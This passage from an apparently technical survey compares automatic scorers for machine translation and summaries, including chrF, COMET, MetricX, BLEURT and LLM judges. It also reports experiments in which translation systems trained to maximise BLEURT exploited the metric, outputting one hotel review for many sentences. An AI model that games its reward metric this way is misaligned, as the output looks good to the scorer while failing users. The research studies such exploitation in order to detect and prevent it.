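chrF's average drops by 0.152 between the good and poor groups, while COMET-22's drops by only 0.043. ROUGE had the same problem with the Reddit summaries, which were often better than their references.

Three pairs are a small group, though, and Czech into German does not fit the pattern. Despite the poor reference, chrF scores higher on that pair than on any of the other 13, so the whole drop comes from Russian and Chinese. Reference quality probably explains part of the variation between languages, but something else must have helped chrF on German.

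### Longer passages, harder texts and coarse scores

Lavie and colleagues suggest several other causes without settling on one: the organisers chose difficult source texts, the passages were longer than in earlier years, each language had fewer passages, and translation quality varied more.

Length is a plausible cause, because trained metrics have learned mostly from ratings of single sentences. Length also helps word-matching formulas, since a paragraph contains many more n-grams than a sentence and one unusual word choice therefore matters less. But attempts to adapt trained metrics to long passages did not raise them to chrF's level. One entry, Roberta-LS, used the COMET framework and was trained on sentences joined into longer passages. It scored 0.509 on Czech, 0.435 on Japanese and 0.432 on Chinese, all below COMET-22. Another, SEGALE-QE, split each passage into sentences, aligned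 them with the source and scored them separately with MetricX. It averaged 0.509, below the 0.524 of MetricX-25 without references. Both entries also differed from the standard metrics in other ways, so they are only weak evidence against length as the cause.

Long passages and difficult texts also can't be the whole explanation, because both affected every language pair and MetricX-25-Ref still beat chrF in eight of them. The length and difficulty of the texts may have reduced MetricX-25-Ref's lead.

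Tie calibration explains much of the LLM judges' weak segment-level performance. The organisers' prompt asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, and a judge that mostly gives round numbers will give many translations the same score. Llama 4 Maverick, an extreme case, scored 0.053 on English into Czech. This is far below chance, and is possible only if it tied most of the translations that people had scored differently. Averaging over many passages removes most of these ties, so the same judge reached 0.655 at system level.

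GPT-4.1's results on Korean fit this explanation. The Korean translations have MQM scores, which depend only on the errors annotators found, so about 46% of the pairs tied. Coarse metric scores do less harm when so many pairs tie, and GPT-4.1 had the highest segment-level score of any entry on Korean, 0.503. But ties do not explain chrF's lead over COMET-22 or MetricX-25, since all three give finely graded scores.

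### Selecting passages by chrF

To save effort, the organisers had people rate only the half of the source passages that the systems had translated most differently, as measured by chrF between the systems' outputs. This choice might have favoured chrF, which was also one of the scorers in the test.

The selection compares the systems only with one another, so it does not directly reward translations that resemble the reference. It could still help chrF by removing passages whose translations differ in few characters. Suppose every system translates a passage almost identically, except that some write "the patient can leave" and others "the patient can't leave". The translations differ greatly in meaning but hardly at all in characters, so the passage is likely to be left out. Translations of the selected passages differ more in wording, which gives chrF more to measure.

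The results for YiSi-1 and BERTScore are the best evidence against a bias specific to chrF, because neither metric counts characters and both did about as well as chrF. The selection might still favour all scorers that match words or tokens, including these two, over those that judge a passage as a whole.

Lavie and colleagues argue that the discarded passages have little effect on the ranking of scorers, but they do not examine the selection as a possible cause of chrF's success. A direct test would be to recompute the scores after people rate a random sample of the discarded half. Choosing passages by how much the systems' translations differ in COMET embeddings would show whether the ranking depends on the selection method. The selection, like length and difficulty, applied to all languages, so it cannot alone explain why chrF's lead was concentrated in two.

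### Languages with little training data

The competition's organisers had already encountered the weakness of neural metrics in rarer languages. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) ranked the systems automatically before the human ratings were ready. It used chrF++ for Bhojpuri and Maasai because the neural metrics disagreed with one another on those languages.

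For Bhojpuri, the human ratings later supported this choice. At the system level, chrF scored 0.847, compared with 0.712 for COMET-22, 0.650 for MetricX-25-Ref and 0.777 for GPT-4.1. BLEU scored higher than chrF, at 0.872.

Maasai provides no such test, because its references arrived too late for the metrics competition. The scorers that could run without references did very badly. Most got 0.489 at segment level, the score for calling every pair a tie, and the best, Claude 4, got 0.555. Against the second set of human ratings, every scorer got 0.673, so none did better than calling every pair a tie. Annotators often marked an entire Maasai passage as a single error, which leaves few differences in quality to detect.

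MetricX-25-Ref slightly outperforms chrF on Estonian, which has far fewer speakers than Bhojpuri or Egyptian Arabic, so the number of speakers alone does not predict when chrF wins. A trained metric may work well on a small language if its training data includes enough of it, but fail on a dialect that resembles a larger language.

Human ratings in the languages being scored can improve a trained metric. *SSA-COMET* (2025) describes a version of COMET trained on tens of thousands of human ratings of translations for African languages. This version significantly outperformed AfriCOMET, an earlier version for the same region, and was competitive with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest LLM judge in the comparison. Adding biomedical judgements had also helped COMET, so its weakness on rare languages seems to come more from its training data than from its design.

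### The 2026 competition

The next competition kept the long passages but changed the references and the rating method. According to WMT (2026), the references were either machine translations that people had corrected or machine output that a program had selected and reviewed. Annotators scored three translations at a time, side by side.

*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its translation models, reproduces some of the official results for eight of the 21 language pairs.

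| Scorer | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, no reference | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| GEMBA-poly (Llama 3.3 70B), no reference | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| BERTScore | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| CometKiwi, no reference | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The reversal held only in part, as COMET-22 moved narrowly ahead of chrF at segment level while chrF kept its lead at system level. chrF also beat xCOMET-XXL, a much larger trained metric, at both levels. *Hy-MT3* does not include any version of MetricX, the strongest trained metric on most languages in 2025, so its comparison does not establish whether chrF beats the best trained metrics.

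The LLM judges changed position the most. In 2025 they trailed chrF at segment level, and in 2026 the best of them led it by 0.135. One likely reason is better models, since the older Llama 3.3 70B still did worse than chrF. Another is the new segment-level measure, a Pearson correlation between differences in human scores and differences in the scorer's output for translations that annotators saw on the same screen. A judge that gives two translations the same score no longer automatically gets that pair wrong, and it gains by recognising that one translation is far worse than another. Because the measure changed, only the order of the scorers within each year can be compared across the two years, not their segment-level figures.

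The new references make chrF's system-level result more surprising. In experiments by Vamvas and colleagues on TED talks, chrF lost a third of its segment-level correlation when the references were machine-made, but here it still ranked systems better than COMET-22 did. Corrected translations are biased towards the systems that drafted them, which may have helped chrF if those systems were also among the best in the competition. Recomputing the scores for the language pairs with corrected references, without those systems, would test this.

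## Small specialised metrics against large general judges

Even when no scorer has a reference text, a specialised scorer sometimes beats a much larger general one. Gehrmann tested this in two small experiments, one on translations and one on summaries. The winners were off-the-shelf trained metrics, so the results are about specialisation and don't support fixed formulas. The only fixed metric in either experiment, ROUGE-L, came last.

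### CometKiwi on a test for reward models

The translations come from *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), a multilingual test of reward models and LLM judges. For *A Preference-driven Paradigm for Enhanced Translation with Large Language Models*, Zhu, Trenous and colleagues (2024) had collected five translations of each source sentence, one a reference and the other four from a single translation model. Two professional translators scored each translation from 1 to 6. For the hard part of their test, Gureja and colleagues discarded the best and worst translations of each sentence and chose two of the remaining three whose scores were close but at least half a point apart. This part has 100 pairs in each of four translation directions.

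CometKiwi has 550 million parameters and takes only the source and the translation as input. The judges and reward models get the same information, because their prompt contains the source. The table shows each scorer's agreement with humans in per cent. It includes Gehrmann's three scorers and some others that Gureja and colleagues had tested on the same pairs.

| Scorer | Type | German–English | Chinese–English | English–German | English–Chinese | Average |
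|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | trained metric | 59 | 59 | 68 | 86 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 71 | 77 | 61 | 80 | 72.3 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | LLM judge | 62 | 76 | 69 | 79 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 62.5 | 72 | 66 | 84 | 71.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | LLM judge | 57.5 | 52 | 66 | 85 | 65.1 |
| Eurus RM 7B | reward model | 59 | 74 | 61 | 82 | 69.0 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | reward model | 67 | 72 | 60 | 74 | 68.3 |
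| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | reward model | 67 | 72 | 58 | 76 | 68.3 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B RM | reward model | 60 | 68 | 55 | 77 | 65.0 |

CometKiwi leads only on translation out of English, and only when German and Chinese are averaged. It scores 77.0%, compared with 74.0% for Aya Expanse and 70.5% for GPT-4o, though Aya Expanse is a point ahead on German. CometKiwi scores 59% on translation into English, far below GPT-4o's 74% and Aya Expanse's 69%.

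Even CometKiwi's lead in translation out of English is uncertain. With 200 pairs, each average has a standard error of about 3 points, and two judges that Gehrmann left out, Gemma 2 9B (75.5%) and GPT-4 Turbo (75.0%), come close. Tülu 2 13B DPO, a language model that serves as its own reward model, matches CometKiwi's 86% on Chinese. CometKiwi's 15-point deficit to GPT-4o in translation into English is much harder to attribute to chance.

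CometKiwi beats all four conventional reward models on translations out of English, by 5.5 to 11 points, but loses to all of them on translations into English, by 5 to 10.5 points. Over the four translation directions it is about level with them, although the smallest reward model is more than 12 times its size.

CometKiwi's training may explain why the direction of translation matters so much. Rei, Treviso and colleagues (*CometKiwi*, 2022) first trained it on 657,000 WMT judgements covering 24 language pairs. The pairs they list for the second stage include English into German and English into Chinese, but not German or Chinese into English. If this is the reason, CometKiwi is specialised in particular directions as well as in translation.

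Gureja and colleagues also put the LLM judges at a disadvantage by giving them a prompt written for chatbot answers, with instructions to consider helpfulness, depth, creativity and level of detail. A prompt about mistranslations and omissions, which a translator would look for, might have raised the judges' scores. But the prompt can't explain CometKiwi's lead over the conventional reward models, which don't use it.

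Both the specialised metrics and the general judges have improved. *Scaling up CometKiwi* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) reports correlations with human judgements up to 10 points higher than those of the version Gehrmann used. In the 2025 WMT competition, GPT-4.1 as a judge was level with CometKiwi on single passages and far ahead on whole systems.

### Does the article support the summary?

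The second experiment concerns whether a summary contains only information that its source article supports. For *SEAHORSE* (2023), Clark, Rijhwani and colleagues, including Gehrmann, collected ratings of about 96,000 summaries in six languages. Trained annotators answered yes or no to questions about six qualities, including this one. The team then fine-tuned a separate copy of mT5, a multilingual language model, to predict the answers for each quality.

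Gehrmann gave six LLM judges the annotators' instructions and asked each for a yes or no, after adjusting the prompt on separate validation data. The judges included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with a large reasoning budget.

| Scorer | Correlation with annotators | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L between summary and article | 0.13 | |
| mT5 trained to decide whether one text follows from another | 0.43 | |
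| Six LLM judges | 0.42 to 0.50 | 70.1% to 73.9% |
| mT5 trained on SEAHORSE, 1.2 billion parameters | 0.55 | |
| mT5 trained on SEAHORSE, 13 billion parameters | 0.59 | |

The metric that scored 0.59 is not small, but its 1.2-billion-parameter version also beats every judge. ROUGE-L does badly partly because it has no reference summary here, so it compares the summary with the whole article. A false summary that reuses the article's words can easily score well.

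The gap between 0.59 and 0.50 is less reliable than it looks because the two scores probably come from different sets of summaries. The judges rated only 7,793 of the 18,330 test summaries, because some of the articles were unavailable. The figures for ROUGE-L and the mT5 models are identical to those Clark and colleagues had published for the whole test set, so Gehrmann probably copied them. The trained metric may do better or worse on the smaller set.

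The judges also had to answer yes or no, while the trained metric appears to give graded scores. Clark and colleagues report that the metric scores a supported summary above an unsupported one about 85% of the time. If it gave only yes-or-no answers, that rate would imply a correlation of about 0.7, not 0.59.

This measure favours graded scores. Suppose a scorer sorts summaries into four equal groups, in which annotators accept 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of the summaries. If it uses these percentages as its scores, their correlation with the annotators' answers is 0.58. If it instead outputs yes for the first two groups and no for the others, it is right 75% of the time and the correlation falls to 0.50. The scorer is equally good at telling the summaries apart in both cases, so the format of the answers could account for most of the gap. Comparing the metric's accuracy with that of the judges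 on the same summaries would show whether it does, but Gehrmann gives accuracy only for the judges.

### When two judges agree more than people do

The two reasoning models agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries, while pairs of human annotators agreed on 73%. Gehrmann infers that the models rely on similar features of the text.

The judges' accuracies show how often they disagree with people on the same summaries. All six judges match the annotators on 70% to 74% of summaries. Two such judges that agree with each other 89% of the time must both disagree with the annotator on about 22% of summaries, compared with about 8% if their errors were independent.

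Language models learn from much the same text, so shared blind spots could explain why both models contradict the annotator on the same summaries. But the annotators may also be wrong on many of these summaries. They agree with the judges about as often as with one another, and most summaries have only one rating. Having experts rate the disputed summaries again would show whether the models or the annotators are right.

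The trained metric may have won partly because its training labels came from the same pool of annotators as the test labels, working under the same instructions on summaries by the same systems. If those annotators tend to accept, say, a small inference that the article doesn't state, the metric can learn to accept it too, while a judge that applies the written definition strictly loses points. Gehrmann acknowledges that such annotation quirks might explain the judges' lower scores.

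The metric must have learned more than quirks, because it also works on other collections. On mFACE, a set of summaries with separate human ratings, its correlation with ratings of the same quality was 0.52 across 45 languages, compared with 0.34 for the mT5 model trained on general inference. On another benchmark, it beat a similar English inference model on all five summarisation sets, but was slightly behind on dialogue and far behind on two sets from which the inference model had training data. Gehrmann did not run the LLM judges on any of these collections, where the metric would lose the advantage of being tested on the collection it was trained on.

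### Fine-tuned judges away from home

Gehrmann notes that the SEAHORSE result disagrees with *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024), which found that GPT-4 generally outperforms smaller models fine-tuned to judge text. The two findings are easier to reconcile than Gehrmann's comparison suggests.

Huang and colleagues tested four fine-tuned judges on their own test sets and on one another's. On its own set, Prometheus reached a correlation of about 0.87 with the target ratings, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. The other three came within 2 to 7 points of GPT-4 on their own sets. The judges did much worse on one another's sets. Prometheus picked the better answer in only 54% of cases on the test set of another judge, JudgeLM, compared with 84% for GPT-4. JudgeLM's correlation on the Prometheus set was about 0.4.

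The fine-tuned judges also often failed to choose the right answer when the wrong one was more fluent or more detailed. They chose correctly in 17% to 47% of these cases, depending on the judge and the type of misleading answer, while GPT-4 did so in 64% to 77%. In a test of whether summaries contained invented information, two of the fine-tuned judges scored 53% and 45%, and GPT-4 scored 72%.

These judges were trained to grade answers in general, whereas the SEAHORSE metric was trained for the exact question in Gehrmann's test. Both papers therefore fit the pattern from biomedical translation, where trained metrics lost much of their lead on text unlike their training data.

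### Two fields that rarely cite each other

Gehrmann thinks the experiments show what is lost because metric and reward-model researchers rarely cite each other. Gureja and colleagues, for instance, concluded that hard translations need more sophisticated mechanisms, but tested no translation metrics. OpenAI's 2020 summarisation study compared its reward models with ROUGE but not with the newer metrics that compare meaning.

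To measure how separate the two fields are, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts of the works they cite for words typical of each field. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to work with words such as "reward" or "policy", and few were to work on metrics. In metrics papers, 15% to 20% of citations were to their own field. Of the citations in reward-model papers, 62% were to papers less than two years old, compared with 47% in metrics papers.

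Gehrmann admits that the method is crude. The terms "policy" and "reinforcement" also match papers on robots and games, which inflates the share for reward models, and a young field tends to cite recent papers. The scarcity of citations between the fields does not prove that either has suffered, though the two experiments are modest evidence that reward models have. Gehrmann recommends testing new scorers on the benchmarks of both fields, which makes sense whatever the exact percentages are, but advises against merging the fields, because a scorer becomes a less reliable measure of the result when developers use it as a training target.

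### Combining metrics and judges

Specialised metrics and general judges can also be used together. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combine existing metrics with LLM judges to suit a new task, using fewer than 100 human ratings. They present this as an alternative to a reward model, which typically needs thousands of ratings.

A language model first writes 17 judges for the task, most of them covering a single criterion or a detailed rubric. A search then picks the most relevant scorers from these and from a bank of 48 published metrics. Finally, a regression weights the scorers. If X holds their standardised scores and y the human ratings, measured from their mean, the weights are

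$$w=\frac{X^{\top}y}{\lVert X^{\top}y\rVert}.$$

Each scorer's weight is proportional to its own correlation with the human ratings. This works even when there are more scorers than ratings, but two scorers that measure the same thing both get their full weight. The program keeps the scorers with the largest weights, fits the regression again and drops any generated judge that correlates negatively with the human ratings.

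The table gives Kendall correlations with human ratings. The first results column is for the published metric that did best on validation data, and the results in the other columns depend on which language model is the judge.

| Task | Best single metric | Judge, GPT-4o-mini | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini | Judge, Qwen3-32B | AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.246 | 0.272 | 0.321 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
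| Chatbot answers | 0.327 | 0.259 | 0.324 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.334 | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Code suggestions | 0.138 | 0.069 | 0.160 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans | 0.074 | 0.199 | −0.034 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

With Qwen3-32B, the combination has the highest correlation on all five tasks, but its lead is tiny on chatbot answers and code. With GPT-4o-mini, it fails on travel plans, which had only 72 examples. Ryan and colleagues claim an improvement of up to 33.4% over an LLM judge, but in their own results the gain on product descriptions is 40% with Qwen3-32B and 107% with GPT-4o-mini.

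The single metrics beat the GPT-4o-mini judge on three of the five tasks, but they beat the Qwen3-32B judge only on code. Only the sentence-simplification data include references, so BLEU and similar formulas could not be computed for the other four tasks.

Ryan and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model directly on the human ratings, much as Clark and colleagues had done with mT5. Its correlation was below 0.08 on every task except travel plans, where the result varied widely between runs. The SEAHORSE metrics were trained on tens of thousands of ratings, more than most developers of a new application can collect.

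## Translation systems optimised for BLEURT and COMET

BLEURT and COMET were trained on ratings of translations by ordinary systems. A system that maximises either metric may produce text unlike anything the raters saw, and a high score for such text may say little about its quality. Researchers have maximised these metrics both in training and when choosing among finished translations. Training to maximise BLEURT made some systems useless even as their BLEURT scores rose. But when researchers used BLEURT to choose among many translations from a system, professional translators found fewer errors in the chosen translations than in those chosen with BLEU.

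### Training on one metric at a time

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained ordinary translation models for six language directions, then fine-tuned copies of them on one metric at a time. They used minimum risk training, an older relative of GRPO. For each source text x with reference y, the model proposes a set of candidate translations $\mathcal{Y}(x)$, and training minimises the expected loss:

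$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\sum_{(x,y)}\;\sum_{\hat{y}\in\mathcal{Y}(x)}P(\hat{y}\mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\hat{y},y).$$

P is the probability the model gives to a candidate, and Δ is a loss that falls as the metric's score rises, such as 1 minus the score. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 and losses of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.13. The risk is 0.337. Training lowers it by moving probability to the third candidate, and the risk would be 0.13 if that candidate had all the probability. The calculation is the same whether the third candidate is an excellent translation or a bad one that the metric overrates.

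The next table gives the relative change in each score for English-to-German translation when the maximised metric peaked. UniTE is a trained metric similar to COMET. BARTScore, which was not trained on quality ratings, uses the probability that BART, a text generator, assigns to the translation.

| Metric maximised | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET | Steps to the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
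| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% | 100 |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | +13.4% | 550 |
| UniTE, without the source | +19.1% | −31.7% | +2.7% | 400 |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −435% | 5,750 |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −574% | 1,950 |

A fall of more than 100% means that a positive score became negative. The system trained on BLEURT had stopped translating. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced the same German hotel review, which praises the location and staff and contains a nonexistent word. For another 386, it produced the same review with one extra capital letter. BLEURT gave this review 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when it was "a". Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation because it scores well against any reference.

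One suggested cause is bias in the training data. The English–German corpus contains many similar hotel reviews, so a translation model can easily produce one, and BLEURT may score such text too highly because its own training data came from similar sources. The other suggested cause is the design of the metric. BARTScore gives high scores to text that is easy to generate, and a German-to-English system optimised for it often produced only "Mallorca!" repeated many times.

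The hotel reviews can't fully explain BLEURT's failure, because the German-to-English system was trained on the same corpus and maximising BLEURT did it little harm.

| Direction, maximising BLEURT | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| English–Chinese | +29.0% | −97% | −349% |
| English–Finnish | +2.2% | −51% | −8% |
| German–English | +0.4% | −1% | +3% |
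| Chinese–English | +1.7% | −7% | +12% |
| Finnish–English | +0.3% | −4% | +1% |

All three systems that translated into English kept most of their BLEU score and improved on COMET. BLEURT may be harder to exploit in English because it learned from more English text, but Yan and colleagues did not test this. They also did not remove the hotel reviews and retrain, which would show how much the reviews matter.

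Training on BLEU caused no damage in this experiment, but this was a weak test. Yan and colleagues had already selected the starting models by their BLEU scores, and further training on BLEU raised those scores by less than 1% in every translation direction. A universal translation for BLEU is hard to imagine, since a fixed sentence shares few word sequences with unrelated references. But earlier systems exploited BLEU in other ways, and the models in this experiment hardly changed enough to reveal such weaknesses.

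The results also don't divide neatly into fixed and trained metrics, because COMET and UniTE were trained on human ratings and did not collapse, while BARTScore collapsed without such training. COMET's score stopped rising after 550 steps, so the English-to-German system apparently found no text that COMET overrated as badly as BLEURT overrated the hotel review.

Yan and colleagues tried two remedies for English into German. The first adds the ordinary translation objective, which rewards the model for predicting each word of the reference:

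$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}.$$

With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, scores on the trained metrics improved, while BLEU and BERTScore stayed roughly level. The second remedy combines BLEURT with another metric. Adding either BERTScore or COMET prevented the collapse, and adding COMET also raised the COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%.

Yan and colleagues checked for repeated output by measuring the entropy of the translations, which is highest when every sentence is different. Entropy was 6.58 with BLEURT alone and 11.55 with either combination. The maximum for 3,003 sentences is log₂ 3003, or 11.55, so practically every translation was unique with the combinations. This shows that the hotel review was no longer repeated, but only other automatic metrics support the claim that the translations improved.

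### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

A metric can also choose translations without changing the model that writes them. In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, the model samples many translations of a sentence, and the metric compares each one with the others. No human reference exists at this point, so the samples serve as substitute references. With C for the candidates, S for the substitute references (usually the same set) and u for the metric, the method selects

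$$y^{*}=\arg\max_{h\in C}\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}u(h,s).$$

Suppose the source says that a firm sold 40 trams in 2019, and the model offers three translations:

- A: "The firm sold 40 trams in 2019"
- B: "The company sold 40 trams in 2018"
- C: "In 2019 the company sold 40 trams"

The next table compares each candidate with the others by word overlap (the share of the seven words that two candidates have in common) and by invented scores for a trained metric that is only slightly sensitive to the year.

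| | Word overlap | Trained metric |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| A with C | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| B with C | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| *Average for A* | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| *Average for B* | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| *Average for C* | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Word overlap selects C, which is correct. The trained metric selects B because B has the same word order as A and the same noun as C. B has the wrong year, although A and C both have the right one.

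The method is still in use. In *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) applied it with BLEU, chrF, COMET and BERTScore, and found that its behaviour depended mainly on the metric and much less on the task.

### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found errors in numbers and names when COMET chose among 100 samples per sentence. In one German source sentence, a musician called Green had left a band in 1970. The translation that chrF++ selected kept the year, but the one that COMET selected changed it to 1980. In another sentence, COMET selected a translation that spelled the Algerian president's name "Tebboene" instead of "Tebboune".

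They then checked about 1,000 sentences in each direction between German and English. The F1 scores in the table measure how well numbers in the translations match those in the source, and how well people's names match those in the reference. The error rates come from a manual check that excluded false alarms, such as "15:00" for "3 pm". One version of COMET was trained on overall ratings and the other on MQM annotations.

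| Selection method | Wrong numbers | Number F1, German–English | Number F1, English–German | Name F1, German–English | Name F1, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| BLEU | 4.4% | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| chrF++ | 4.6% | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| COMET, ratings | 7.2% | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| COMET, MQM | 16.6% | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |
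| COMET, ratings, retrained | | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

Both versions of COMET did worse than chrF++ on every measure, although the ratings version matched BLEU on names in translation into English. The MQM version chose wrong numbers more than three times as often as either fixed metric. Fixed metrics were therefore the safer choice for MBR decoding, but beam search, which looks for a translation to which the model assigns a high probability, translated numbers and names more accurately than MBR decoding with any of the metrics on every measure.

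To find out why COMET misses these errors, Amrhein and Sennrich altered correct translations and measured how far their COMET scores fell. On average, altering a number lowered the score by 0.037 points, altering a name by 0.068 and altering an ordinary noun by 0.232. The scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, so a harmless difference in wording can change the score more than a wrong number does. Using human references instead of samples made COMET more sensitive to all three kinds of change, but altering a noun still lowered the score about five times as much as altering a number, so poor substitute references can't fully explain the problem.

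One remedy is to train COMET on examples of the error. Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 translations with corrupted numbers or names to the 640,000 original training examples, and lowered the corrupted translations' scores by up to 0.8. The retrained metric correlated with human judgements about as well as before, and the translations selected with it contained fewer wrong numbers and names, as the last row of the table shows. In translation into English, it overtook chrF++ on numbers and BLEU on names, but it remained behind both metrics in translation into German.

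Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that XLM-RoBERTa, the language model inside COMET, represents different numbers and rare names too similarly for later training to separate them. If so, COMET's weakness comes from XLM-RoBERTa. But they tested only one way of creating training examples, and only on German and English.

### What professional translators preferred

A translation with fewer wrong numbers isn't necessarily better overall. In the most direct test with human readers, *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) used five metrics to choose among 1,000 sample translations of each sentence. Nine professional translators then marked the errors in the chosen translations. A minor error usually counted as 1 point and a major one as 5, so lower scores are better.

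| Selection method | Errors, English–German | Errors, German–English | BLEU, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.030 | 0.345 | 34.3 |
| BLEU | 1.855 | 0.323 | 34.7 |
| chrF | 2.139 | 0.380 | 34.2 |
| YiSi-1 | 2.445 | 0.307 | 34.2 |
| BLEURT, older version | 1.571 | 0.302 | 29.2 |
| BLEURT, newer version | 1.661 | 0.272 | 25.4 |

Translations selected using BLEURT had the fewest errors in both directions. For English into German, they had 10% to 15% fewer error points than those selected using BLEU, and their improvement over plain beam search was statistically significant. Translations into German selected using chrF were worse than those from beam search. Freitag and colleagues do not report a significance test of BLEURT against BLEU, and the differences into English are small.

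The last column affects how to read the training experiments. With the newer BLEURT, the BLEU score fell by about a quarter, although the translators found fewer errors. The translations selected using BLEURT had less predictable wording, which shares fewer phrases with a reference. The 14.8% fall in BLEU when Yan and colleagues maximised COMET therefore doesn't prove that the translations got worse. The copies of the hotel review are much better evidence that maximising BLEURT made translations worse.

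BLEURT probably did well here because MBR decoding can choose only from outputs the translation model already produces. An ordinary model would rarely translate an unrelated sentence as a hotel review, so there would be few such outputs to select. Training removes this limit because it changes what the model produces.

The quality of the samples still matters. Freitag and colleagues repeated the test with a translation model about a quarter of the size and asked professionals to rate the translations from 0 to 6. Translations chosen by BLEURT scored 4.67 with the large model, against 4.47 for beam search, but only 3.55 with the small one, against 4.31. Amrhein and Sennrich also used a small translation model and only 100 samples, so their samples may have contained more errors that COMET doesn't detect. This doesn't explain why choosing by the fixed metrics gave fewer wrong numbers from the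 same samples.

Choosing translations without any comparison text worked badly even with the large model. Outputs selected with two versions of COMET-QE, which scores a translation against the source alone, received ratings of 4.05 and 3.44. Some had nothing to do with the source. MBR decoding usually gives such a sample a low score because it differs from the others, but COMET-QE scores each sample separately.

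### Metric interference

A metric that helps produce translations can't fairly evaluate them. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this problem metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. Their definition also includes evaluation by a related metric that makes similar mistakes. In one experiment, a translation model with 7 billion parameters generated 20 Chinese candidates for each English text, and the researchers used each of four metrics in turn to choose among them. The baseline was greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

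| Selection method | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 86.76 |
| BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 86.82 |
| COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 |

Choosing translations by COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points and lowered chrF by 3.48. xCOMET also rose, while BLEU and BLEURT fell. Choosing by BLEU didn't raise BLEU, possibly because the other samples were poor substitutes for a human reference.

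COMET and chrF agreed on whether a translation had improved for about 63% of the texts. For about another 33%, COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average, which would normally indicate a clear improvement. Pombal and colleagues found a similar distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings.

They also found the effect, though weaker, in COMET's scores when BLEURT had chosen the translations. This casts doubt on the common precaution of checking a system with a metric it wasn't optimised for. *CRPO* (2025), for example, trains translation models with metrics from the COMET family and uses BLEURT as an outside check. BLEURT and the COMET metrics were both trained on WMT ratings, so they may share blind spots.

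The effect appeared in the 2024 WMT translation competition. Tower-v2, a system that used COMET to choose its translations, ranked first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human ratings.

chrF, a fixed metric, was the least accurate at judging Tower-v2. Pombal and colleagues measured soft pairwise accuracy on pairs of systems that included Tower-v2, and chrF scored 0.596, compared with 0.828 for COMET and 0.822 for MetricX. When they compared Tower-v2 only with the strongest other systems, chrF fell to 0.456 and COMET to 0.678. chrF does not share COMET's bias, but it probably underrates any system whose wording departs from the reference, as BLEU did in the experiment by Freitag and colleagues. In the 2025 competition, systems like Tower-v2 hurt COMET-22's ranking much more than chrF's, so the better independent check may change from year to year.

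Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. It learns to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations chosen without any metric, and then replaces the suspect COMET scores with its predictions. MintAdjust's accuracy was 0.828 on all pairs, the same as COMET's, and 0.685 on the strongest systems, slightly above COMET's 0.678. Versions that combined only fixed metrics were much less accurate, scoring between 0.601 and 0.651 on all pairs.

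### BLEU, COMET and mixed rewards in GRPO

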